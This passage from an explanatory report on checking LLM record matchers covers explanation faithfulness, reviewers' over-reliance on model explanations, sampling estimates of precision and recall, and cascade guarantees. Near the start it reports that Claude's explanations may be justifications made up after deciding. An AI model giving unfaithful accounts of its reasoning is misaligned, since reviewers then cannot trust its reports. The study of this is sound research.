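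The pattern for Claude's counterfactuals was less clear. With the plain prompt, they flipped the answer about 12 percentage points more often when the decision was wrong than when it was right. With the other two prompts, they flipped it 13 and 11 points less often when the decision was wrong.

Teofili and colleagues suggest that Claude may be making up a justification after deciding. They also mention that difficult pairs may cause both the wrong decision and the poor explanation. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and neither explains why the other two models showed so little difference.

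The size of Claude's gap is uncertain because the study doesn't state how it calculated F1 for wrong decisions alone. If it scored them against the correct answers, F1 would start at zero and couldn't fall, because a wrong decision can't be a correctly declared match. The researchers may instead have compared the new answers with the model's original ones. Some data sets, such as the restaurant records, also contribute few or no errors. The contrast between Claude and the other models is more informative than the exact figures, since the study presumably scored them all the same way.

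An operator could try to use such a gap as a warning sign by testing each explanation and sending the pair to a reviewer if the explanation fails. The study didn't try this. It would require extra model calls for every pair, and the results for ChatGPT-5 and Llama suggest it wouldn't work with every model.

### Sorting known errors into classes

Explanations can also help after someone has found the errors. Peeters and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain each decision by listing the details it had compared, each with a similarity and an importance. The importance was between −1 (evidence against a match) and 1 (evidence for one). GPT-4 had matched two listings of a Night Owl video recorder, and it gave the recorder's model an importance of 0.40, the brand 0.30 and the price 0.20. It gave the hard drive −0.10 because only one listing mentioned its size.

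A program can average these lists over many pairs. In the Walmart–Amazon data, the brand had an average importance of 0.78 in matches but −0.04 in non-matches, while the product model had 0.63 and −0.77. This makes sense, since different products often share a brand. The similarity scores also correlated with standard measures of text similarity, at 0.73 to 0.85. Neither result shows that the importance scores reflect how the model decided. The researchers compared a sample of the explanations with the decisions by hand and found them consistent, but didn't change the records to see whether the decisions changed.

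They then gave GPT-4-turbo all the wrong decisions from two data sets, with their explanations, and asked it to propose classes of error. There were 52 errors in the DBLP–Scholar data and 41 in the Walmart–Amazon data. Three experts judged which errors belonged to each class. These are some of the larger classes:

| Data set | Type of error | Class proposed by the model | Errors in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
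| DBLP–Scholar | Missed match | The same journal or conference appears in different forms | 14 of 26 |
| DBLP–Scholar | False match | The match rests on incomplete author lists or titles | 19 of 26 |
| Walmart–Amazon | Missed match | The prices differ | 12 of 15 |
| Walmart–Amazon | False match | Matching details get too much weight | 23 of 26 |

An error could belong to several classes. When GPT-4-turbo assigned the errors to its own classes, it agreed with the experts in 84 to 88 percent of cases for three of the four groups of errors. A baseline that always gave the experts' more common answer for each class would have agreed with them in 61 to 68 percent.

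For the false matches in the Walmart–Amazon data, agreement between the model and the experts was only 73 percent. The experts assigned nearly every error to the class for giving too much weight to matching details, but the model rarely used it. That class also has little practical use, because it describes almost any false match between similar products.

The class about journal and conference names is more useful because it suggests a remedy. An engineer can standardize the names, run the matcher again and count how many of the 14 missed matches it now finds. This works even if GPT-4's explanations were unfaithful, because it tests the suspected cause directly.

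An explanation can also help trace a matcher's errors to the labelled pairs it was trained on. CERTEM takes the values that most influenced a wrong decision and counts how often they occur in matching and non-matching training pairs. If a brand appears only in non-matching pairs, for example, the matcher may have learned to reject pairs that contain it. CERTEM can also add altered versions of the misjudged pair to the training data and retrain the matcher.

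Peeters and colleagues could select the 93 errors because their benchmarks include the correct answers. A company with a million unchecked matches doesn't know which ones are wrong. If it gave GPT-4-turbo a random selection of them and asked why they were wrong, the model might propose equally convincing classes of error for matches that were right.

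## Whether people catch more errors when they read explanations

The faithfulness of an explanation doesn't determine whether it helps reviewers, who may notice a mistake because of an unfaithful explanation or never read a faithful one. To measure the effect on reviewers, researchers have to give people a set of decisions that includes wrong ones and count how many of those they catch. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for record matching. In the closest one, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had people check values that a language model had extracted into a table.

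### Checking values in a table

Each of 162 members of the public checked 15 values, such as a study's location or main finding, from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to extract the correct values and to write plausible wrong ones. About 30 percent of the values people saw were wrong. One group of 54 people could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as most relevant to the value, and the last saw only an explanation by the same model.

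| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Values accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong values caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct values accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let *w* be the share of wrong values that people accept. The correct values they accept add equally to the acceptance rate and to accuracy, so the difference between the two rates depends only on the wrong values:

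acceptance − accuracy = 0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3(2*w* − 1)

For the people who read explanations, the difference is 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6. They missed about 60 percent of the wrong values, while the people with the full article missed about 26 percent.

Despite this, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the people who read explanations accepted nearly all the correct values, which made up 70 percent of the total. They were about as confident in their judgements as the others, and they had more trust in the AI that had filled in the table (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups).

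The way the researchers produced the explanations probably accounts for much of this. Their prompt gave the model the article and the value and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. People may therefore have taken a one-sided argument for an independent check. For some wrong values, the model did explain why the value was wrong, and the researchers kept those replies. Asking the model to check the value might have given better results. A matcher that gives reasons along with its decision is closer to the version CSIRO tested, because its reasons usually support the decision.

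In an exploratory analysis, the kind of value also mattered. Accuracy was similar in all groups for short values such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. A repaired town name is like the short values, but deciding whether two companies are the same draws on several fields and may be more like the summaries.

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people hardly opened the supporting information, so these results apply to reviewers who look at what they are given. The participants also had no stake in the table. People who curate data for a living might be more critical.

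### What reviewers get wrong without a model's reasons

Reviewers make errors of their own. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, gave 51 people, many of them data scientists, software developers or analysts, short cleaning tasks based on Canadian census data. The tasks included no model explanations.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag suspicious records | 31 of 51 flagged at least one record that was unusual but valid |
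| Flag suspicious records in a table with uneven formatting | 29 of 51 flagged a record that differed only in format, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals |
| Decide whether Li Wei and Wei Li are the same person | 24 of 51 merged them |
| Fill in a volunteer's missing income or leave it blank | 34 of 51 left it blank |
| Reconsider a teacher's education after software suggests "high school" | 5 of 51 switched to the suggestion |

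People who merged Li Wei with Wei Li were as confident as those who kept them apart, so a reviewer's confidence would not have revealed the false match. However, the correct answer is less clear than the study suggests. One record lists an HR manager who earns $72,000 and the other a people operations lead who earns $71,000, titles that can describe much the same job. Chinese names put the family name first, so one person's name can easily appear in both orders. The researchers designed the records as two people, but a careful reviewer might conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Still, nearly half the participants merged the records on this weak evidence.

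AbdElazim and colleagues also treat the blank income as a bias, because zero would be a plausible value for a volunteer. But in a matching pipeline, leaving a blank is often safer than guessing, as the wrong town in S1 showed.

The low number who followed the software is only mildly reassuring. The 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 21 percent, and the suggestion was easy to reject because teachers normally need a degree. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion. A silent error is harder to reject because it looks plausible. However, of the 46 people who changed a decision after seeing which records an expert had flagged, 31 moved towards the expert's view.

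### Explanations with nothing to check them against

Sometimes a reviewer has only the model's answer and explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates who could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

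| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 67.7% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and about 4 points for wrong ones. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for the one-sided argument. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase false trust.

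Only arguments for and against led people both to accept the fewest wrong answers and to accept more right answers than they did with the answer alone. But each rate rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. People's ratings were a poor guide to which format worked, since they rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83 percent of cases, more often than any other format.

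Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ran a similar test with 19 students who knew enough mathematics to check many of the answers themselves. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without the model's justification and 80.9 percent with it. The difference of four judgements out of 152 is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

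To compare many more justifications, the researchers used language models as readers. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether each answer was right and whether the reader had judged it correctly without the justification, then averaged the reader's accuracy across the groups. A reader that accepts every answer scores 0.5, no matter how accurate the model that wrote the answers is.

More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because of wrong answers. In one model family, training on people's preferences seems to have made errors harder to spot. On a set of school mathematics problems, readers given a justification caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without one, but 60% after the model had this training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that reveal errors. Adding outside information, such as conflicting solutions to the same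 problem or fact-check results, helped, but rewording a justification or adding expressions of confidence didn't.

These results come from model readers, which agreed only moderately with the students. If the results also hold for people and for matching, a better matcher would make fewer errors but give more convincing reasons for the ones it still made.

### When the evidence is on the screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not measurably increase over-reliance. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a model's verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page.

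| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used a correct verdict | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how people used the verdicts were not significant, though the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed smaller ones. The explanations also didn't noticeably help people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. People read less when they had explanations, which could do more harm where the evidence is longer or harder to interpret than two short documents.

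Evidence has to be easy to reach, or few people will look at it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked links to outside sources. In their own experiment, where the documents were part of the page, all but three participants opened at least one.

A model can also help people find evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt collection cases met the legal requirements for a judgment. The files averaged about 55 pages. For each requirement, a model gave a recommendation and cited quotations or tables, which the software highlighted in the original file. Students with this help were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than students without it. The gains were largest for requirements that took a long search to check.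 No group received recommendations without citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest difference between the experiments is whether people could check the explanation against a source. In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation replaced the article, and in the exam experiment there was no source. In the fact-checking experiment, people could compare the explanation with the documents, and some reported spotting errors in the model's logic that way.

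The explanations also differed in content. CSIRO prompted the model for a justification, while the fact-checking explanations cited particular passages in the evidence, which a reader can look up, and described how they affected the verdict. The tasks differed too. The mathematics students could often work out the answer, so they needed the model's reasons less, while the exam participants were close to guessing. Because these differences occur together, comparing the experiments can't show how much each one matters.

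In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 271 people a short summary and three news articles, and asked which article the summary described. Everyone saw the full articles and a model's similarity scores. Only the highlighting differed between groups, so the study isolated its effect. In the 12 hard questions, the articles covered similar events and differed in small details, like the product variants that confuse record matchers.

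| Highlighting in the articles | Correct answers on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| Words that raised or lowered the model's score (SHAP) | 35.2% | – |
| Key sentences from a summarising program | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% | 32.9 |

SHAP, like Lemon in the previous section, is a post-hoc method that estimates how much each word influenced the model. People did worse with it than with no highlighting. The model's top-scoring article was correct in only a third of the hard questions, so words that influenced its score could easily distract people from the decisive detail. In an example about a volcano in Chile, only one article mentioned rising rivers, and SHAP didn't highlight that passage clearly. People's 35.2 percent accuracy with SHAP is close to the 33.3 percent they would get by guessing,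 so the result doesn't show whether they followed the model or were just confused.

Highlighting sentences relevant to the question made people faster and more accurate. Most participants in every group said the highlights had helped, including the groups that did worse because of them. For a reviewer of record pairs, this suggests marking the fields that could prove two records different, whether or not the matcher used them.

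### Explanations that people skip

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. About three-quarters of the American adults who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes. Experiments that record people's behaviour show less favourable results.

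*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants first made a choice on their own. In a second step, they saw an AI suggestion, which came with an explanation in most groups, and made a final choice. They spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8 percent of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 percent of those who saw that explanation missed it. However, this was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

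Agreement had a strong effect throughout. People spent only about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them. This makes false matches harder to catch, because when two records look similar, the reviewer's first judgment tends to be the same as the matcher's, which leaves no disagreement to investigate.

When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, they switched 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The explanations therefore hardly helped them tell when the AI was wrong.

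Expertise may offer only limited protection against AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76 percent for crowd workers. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly.

People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or they had confidence in the AI. Some hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less. A single match between two small suppliers is likely to get only a quick glance, even though thousands of such decisions together can matter a great deal.

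### Thousands of record pairs

In most of these experiments, between 27 and 50 percent of the model's answers were wrong. In a list of accepted matches, only 1 percent may be wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and performs as the CSIRO groups did.

| What the reviewer sees | False matches caught | Correct matches rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
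| Full source | 74 | about 900 | 91% |
| Relevant passages | 81 | about 1,600 | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 40 | about 200 | 97% |
| Nothing, and approves every match | 0 | 0 | 99% |

Explanations now appear to give much better results than passages, although the reviewer misses 60 of the 100 false matches with explanations. A reviewer who approves everything unread scores best. An organisation that measures its reviewers by overall accuracy or speed would therefore reward the behaviour that lets silent errors through. The table also shows that, with passages, about 95 percent of the matches the reviewer rejects are correct.

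The actual rates would probably change as errors became rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on monitoring, which has found that people detect a signal less reliably when it is rare and the watch is long. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a related finding that people pay less attention to automated channels. The CSIRO task took 17 minutes on average, but checking 10,000 matches at the speeds measured there would take 70 to 130 hours, so reviewers would have far more time to become inattentive.

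The finding most likely to apply to record matching is that one-sided reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. This happened with table values and exam problems, and reviewers would have little reason to question matches in a list where almost all are correct. The time savings are less likely to apply. An explanation is much shorter than a news article, but a reviewer can read two records of five fields in a few seconds, perhaps faster than an explanation of them.

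How much it helps to show reviewers evidence depends on what evidence exists. If a reviewer sees N2 beside the repaired S1, the false match looks correct because both records list Newcastle upon Tyne. The useful evidence is the original value, "Newcastle", and the southern office's invoices. Without these, even a reviewer who ignores the model's reasons and reads every field could approve the match.

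Model-written explanations can also add false details. *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching* (2024) reports that people checked a model's explanations for record pairs and found that 15.1 percent contained information the records did not support, and 10.9 percent did not fully follow from the records and the match label. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation would not notice such additions.

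Studies that come closer to match review don't settle whether explanations help people catch more errors. Barlaug tested explanations of a record matcher on 100 people with no experience of the task, but asked them what change to a record would reverse the matcher's decision. Their answers show how well they understand the matcher, and someone can understand it well without knowing that a match is false.

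In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), researchers labelled 406 pairs of software functions as similar or not, then compared their labels with a model's. They re-examined the 12 disagreements using the model's explanations and corrected two of their own labels. The explanations may have helped them notice details they had missed, but a second look without explanations might have led to the same corrections.

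It would be practical to test directly whether explanations help people find rare false matches, by comparing groups that saw the records alone, the records with the model's reasons, or the records with their original values and sources. If each reviewer in a group of 54 judged 500 record pairs, and 1 percent of the pairs were false matches, the group would see 270 errors, slightly more than each CSIRO group saw. At ten seconds a pair, each reviewer would need less than an hour and a half.

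## Estimating the error rate from a checked sample

An operator who can't have people review every match can still estimate how many are wrong by having them carefully check a random sample. Suppose the pipeline has accepted a million matches. A clerk draws 400 at random, compares each with invoices and company registers, and finds 8 false ones. From this validation sample, the clerk estimates that 2 percent of the matches are false, or about 20,000 in the whole file. A different 400 might have contained 5 false matches or 12, so the estimate has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent, or about 9,000 to 39,000 false matches.

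The size of the file makes almost no difference to the accuracy of the estimate. The typical chance error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of false matches and *n* is the number of checks. With 400 checks and 2% false matches, it is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or 0.7 percentage points, whether the file has a million matches or a billion. Four times as many checks would halve it.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the file has none. If 1 percent of the matches were false, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence. For a clean sample of *n* matches, the limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that fewer than one match in 10,000 is false takes about 30,000 checks without an error.

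This arithmetic assumes that the clerk is always right. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article caught about 74 percent of the wrong values but also rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones. If 2 percent of matches were false and clerks made mistakes at the same rates, they would report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.74 + 0.98 × 0.09, or about 10 percent. Most of the errors they reported would be correct matches, so a second person should at least check every match that the first rejects.

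### Why missed matches are hard to find

Checking accepted matches measures precision but not recall. Take the matcher from the earlier example, which found 95,000 of the 100,000 true matches among 10 million candidate pairs. The other 5,000 are among about 9.86 million rejected pairs. A random sample of 2,000 rejected pairs contains one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A sample that contains exactly one is compatible with about 125 to 27,000 missed matches, so recall could be anywhere from 78 percent to almost 100 percent.

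If the matcher returns scores, the operator can assign more of the checks to rejected pairs that nearly passed. This table splits the same 2,000 checks among three score bands.

| Score | Rejected pairs | Pairs checked | True matches found | Estimated missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20,000 | 500 | 90 | 3,600 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 200,000 | 500 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,640,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

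Each checked pair in the top band stands for 40 pairs, and each in the middle band for 400. Multiplying the matches found by these weights gives an estimate of 4,800 missed matches, close to the true 5,000. Without the weights, the 93 matches found in 2,000 checks would suggest that nearly 5 percent of all rejected pairs are missed matches. Statistics Canada usually samples pairs by score this way, according to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024).

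Even if 1,000 checks in the lowest band find no matches, the 3/*n* rule still allows up to about 29,000 missed matches in that band, so the estimate is good only if low scores are reliable. They may not be, because a matcher that doesn't recognise two spellings of the same transliterated name may score the pair close to zero.

Pairs that blocking removed have no score. If blocking keeps 10 million of the ten billion possible pairs between two files of 100,000 records each, it drops 99.9 percent of them. Pavani and colleagues could measure the loss of true matches because their benchmarks include the correct answers. On two of the three data sets they report, a single search index kept 97.7 percent of the true pairs. Adding more indexes and a lookup of exact identifiers raised this to 98.1 percent. If blocking keeps 98 percent of the true matches and the matcher finds 95 percent of those,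 overall recall is about 93 percent, but the estimate from a sample of candidate pairs would be 95 percent.

### Sampling whole entities

Pairs are also a poor unit for judging finished clusters. A cluster of 100 records contains 4,950 pairs, while a cluster of two contains one. In a file with one cluster of 100 and 1,000 clusters of two, 83 percent of randomly drawn pairs would come from the large cluster.

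Binette and colleagues developed an alternative for PatentsView, a public database of American patents. Patents don't carry a unique number for each inventor, so a program has to decide which names refer to the same person. The researchers draw a record at random and have a person find all of that inventor's records. The person starts from the cluster of records the program assigned to that inventor, removes those that don't belong, and searches the whole database for missing ones.

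In the supplier example, a clerk who drew S1 would find it in a cluster with N2, remove N2, and then find N1 by searching for similar names. That one draw reveals a false match and a missed match that blocking had ruled out. A draw also settles many pairs at once. In a file of 1,000,010 records, fully resolving an entity with 10 records identifies 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones.

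Drawing records still favours large entities, since an inventor with 100 patents is 50 times as likely to come up as one with two. But the chance of selection is known, so the analyst can make every inventor count equally by weighting each one by one divided by their number of records. Lauren and colleagues reduce the influence of large clusters by picking one reference record in each cluster and comparing the others only with that one, so a cluster of 100 contributes 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

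Even when entities are the sampling unit, a simple calculation can greatly overestimate precision. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a matcher whose precision on a full data set was 52 percent. Precision computed only among the records of sampled entities was usually close to 100 percent and never below 80.

Precision measured on a sample of inventors can be too high because most of an inventor's namesakes are not in the sample. Suppose a program puts an inventor's four records in a cluster with one record of a namesake. Four of the cluster's ten links are false, so its precision is 60 percent. But a benchmark that includes only the first inventor contains the six correct links and none of the false ones. A corrected estimate also counts links between a sampled inventor's records and other people's records.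 Each of these counts as one half, because sampling either inventor could find the same link.

Two staff members independently worked out which patents belonged to each of the same 100 sampled inventors. Based on their work, PatentsView's estimated precision was 88 and 87 percent and its estimated recall was 95 and 96 percent, whereas simple calculations on existing benchmarks had given nearly perfect precision. With only 100 inventors, the precision estimates have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the staff started from PatentsView's clusters and probably overlooked some errors.

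The 2024 study sampled 400 inventors, and its simulations suggest that 400 to 800 are needed for reliable margins of error. Some samples of 200 contained no missed matches, so their estimated recall was 100 percent with no apparent uncertainty. In the study, F1 differed by about 5 points between inventors with names classed as Asian or Pacific Islander and other inventors, though the margins of error were wide. Binette and colleagues warn against making such comparisons by simply cutting the file down to one group's records, because this removes every false link between that group and the rest.

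Grouping similar items can reduce the time reviewers spend looking up entities. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a sampling method for a related task, in which a program links names in biomedical texts to database entries. The method samples groups of mentions with the same wording, and a reviewer checks a limited number from each group. The reviewer can then research a name once and judge several links.

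### Planted records and known duplicates

Some checks need no human labels, such as using the invented records described earlier to estimate false links. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, recommend adding one invented record for every ten real ones. Suppose an operator adds 10,000 invented suppliers to a file of 100,000, and the matcher links 150 of them to real records in the other file. At that rate, the 100,000 real records would produce about 1,500 false links. If the matcher made 50,000 links between real records, about 3 percent of those would be false.

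The method requires invented records that have no true match, resemble the real ones in their names, towns and other details, and hardly affect how the matcher treats the other records. The operator should repeat the procedure with new invented records and average the results.

In simulations for the FlexRL paper, Robach and colleagues tested the method on eight linkage set-ups. The estimate was within 10 percentage points of the true share of false links in six of them, but for one program it was 8 percent when 51 percent of the links were false. A further risk with language models is that randomly invented records rarely include the kinds of pairs that models tend to confuse, such as a parent company and its subsidiary, or a father and son with the same name. The method also doesn't measure missed matches.

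An operator can estimate recall using known duplicates. If some suppliers have a tax number in both files, the operator hides the numbers, runs the whole pipeline and counts how many of these suppliers it joins. Matches lost in blocking therefore count as misses. However, records with a tax number are probably more complete than the others, so the test is likely to overstate recall for records like S1.

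Planted errors can test repairs in a similar way. An operator can remove one letter from each of 200 correct town names in a copy of the table, then count how many names the model restores and how many undamaged cells it changes. The result holds only for that kind of error, so a model that restores all 200 names could still match an ambiguous name like "Newcastle" to the wrong town.

### Totals, repeated runs and second models

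Comparing row counts and column totals before and after each step takes almost no effort. It catches a file that failed to load, but not a payment that moved from one supplier to another, as in the opening example.

Running the model several times shows which answers are unstable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers to each question. On a set of hard science questions, 77 percent of the results were highly consistent, and 48 percent of those were wrong. The rates for matching will differ, but consistent matches can also be wrong. Rerunning a fixed cleaning program like TabClean's gives no information about accuracy.

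A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Let two matchers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of confusingly similar pairs, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share that both wrongly accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.5 percent of the pairs. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises this to about 2.1 percent. If the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, the figure reaches 5 percent, and comparing their answers reveals none of the better model's errors.

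In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge simple statements as true or false. Each statement had an opposite, so half were false. The average correlation between the models' answers was 0.25. For some combinations, up to 37 percent of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

Using models from different families is a common precaution against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues measured models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the same activity, that share rose slightly.

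Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both answer yes when asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and again when asked whether it is larger, they share at least one error. For record matching, the two questions could be whether two records describe the same company and whether they describe different ones, each in a separate prompt. The number of shared contradictions is a minimum for the number of shared errors, because consistently wrong answers don't contradict each other.

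Two matchers can also agree on a false match because both received the same wrong information, such as the repaired town in S1. People checking a sample therefore need the source records as well as the pipeline's version.

### Guarantees when a cheap model does most of the work

Many systems use a cascade to save money. A cheap model scores every item, the system accepts items with high scores and rejects those with low scores, and a more expensive model decides the rest. Several methods set the score thresholds using a random sample labelled by the expensive model. These methods are designed to meet a chosen target, such as 95 percent precision, with a chosen probability.

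*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) describes one such method, BARGAIN. It starts with a high threshold, tests whether the items above it meet the target, and lowers the threshold step by step while they do. The test works like a series of bets that precision is above the target. With a target of 95 percent, each correct item might raise the stake by 2.5 percent and each wrong one cut it by 47.5 percent. If precision were 95 percent or lower, these bets would not make money on average, and the stake would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing twentyfold. BARGAIN therefore accepts a threshold once the stake has grown that much. In this example, that takes 122 correct items if none are wrong, and about 26 more correct items for each wrong one.

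Because the limit covers the whole sequence of bets, the program can look at the result after every item. With an ordinary 95 percent interval, someone who keeps checking matches until the result looks good will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time, so the clerk with the 400 matches should decide on the sample size in advance.

Some published guarantees don't hold. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, ran several methods 1,000 times on each of 42 benchmarks. They set a target of 95 percent for both precision and recall and allowed a 5 percent chance of missing it. LOTUS, a widely cited system, clearly exceeded that failure rate on 90.5 percent of the benchmarks. In its median result, the lower of precision and recall was 60 percent. It tests many thresholds without correcting for the greater chance that one of them looks good by luck. An extended version of BARGAIN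 and the researchers' own method, ACTIS, never clearly exceeded the allowed failure rate.

A valid guarantee can use up much of the saving. On one set of 10,000 reviews, a system given all the correct answers in advance would have needed the expensive model for 10 percent of them. ACTIS used it for 33 percent and BARGAIN for 65 percent. On a set of images where only one in 1,000 was relevant, BARGAIN sent every image to the expensive model. ACTIS sent 20 percent, because it samples likely positives more often and corrects for this with weights. Its default test uses a large-sample approximation, with extra safeguards for small samples. Without the safeguards, the failure rate reached 23 percent in one case.

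For record matching, the assumptions matter more than the savings:

- **The expensive model counts as the truth.** If it would accept 95 percent of the matches in the result but 10 percent of those are false, precision may be only about 86 percent. BARGAIN's version for precision targets has no middle band, so people could label its sample instead.
- **The table is fixed.** Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, limit their comparison of four such systems to single questions about a collection that doesn't change. A threshold that was safe for last month's pairs carries no guarantee for new ones.
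- **The promise covers only the items the cascade sees.** It excludes matches that blocking dropped, and clustering can still chain the accepted pairs together wrongly.
- **A recall target needs enough true matches.** Zeighami and colleagues proved that when there are few, no method can guarantee recall and also keep precision high.

The audit tested questions about single documents or images, not pairs of records. *Featurized-Decomposition Join* (2025) comes closer to record matching, presenting a method that joins records from different tables and guarantees that it meets a recall target. Its main version requires perfect precision, because joining police records of different incidents could mislead an analyst.

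### When a sample expires

A validation sample measures the error rate of one version of the pipeline on one set of data. New records can lower precision even if the model stays the same. In the first section's example, 50,000 true matches and about 10,000 false ones gave a precision of 83 percent. If both files double in size and the false match rate stays the same, true matches double to 100,000 but false ones quadruple to 40,000, and precision falls to 71 percent. Pavani and colleagues warn that a matcher with 99 percent precision in validation can also get worse when the share of filled fields changes.

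Simple statistics can show that a sample may be out of date. For each release of PatentsView, Binette and colleagues tracked figures such as the average cluster size and the share of inventors who have a namesake. Several figures jumped in about 2021, when the matching program changed. To separate the effect of the program from that of new patents, they recalculated the figures using only records from before August 2017, and the jumps became larger. Such figures don't show whether the matches got better or worse.

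A new model version or a changed prompt also requires a new estimate, since small changes in wording can have large effects. The operator can still score the new version against the entities already resolved, because these show which records belong together regardless of the pipeline's output. After new data arrive, someone has to add the new records of those entities and sample some entities that weren't in the file before.

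When the prompt changes, the clerk can reuse part of the checked sample. Suppose a new prompt keeps 980,000 of the million accepted matches and adds 30,000 others. Of the clerk's 400 checked matches, 392 are still accepted, and 5 of those are false, so the clerk estimates that 12,500 of the kept matches are false. The clerk then needs to check only a sample of the additions. If 20 of 200 are false, the estimate rises by 3,000 to about 15,500, or 1.5 percent of all accepted matches. This works only if the engineers didn't use the 400 matches to choose the prompt. If they tried 20 prompts and kept the one that did best on that sample, part of its advantage is luck, and the clerk has to draw a new sample.

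## Which decisions people should review, and how to undo a wrong merge

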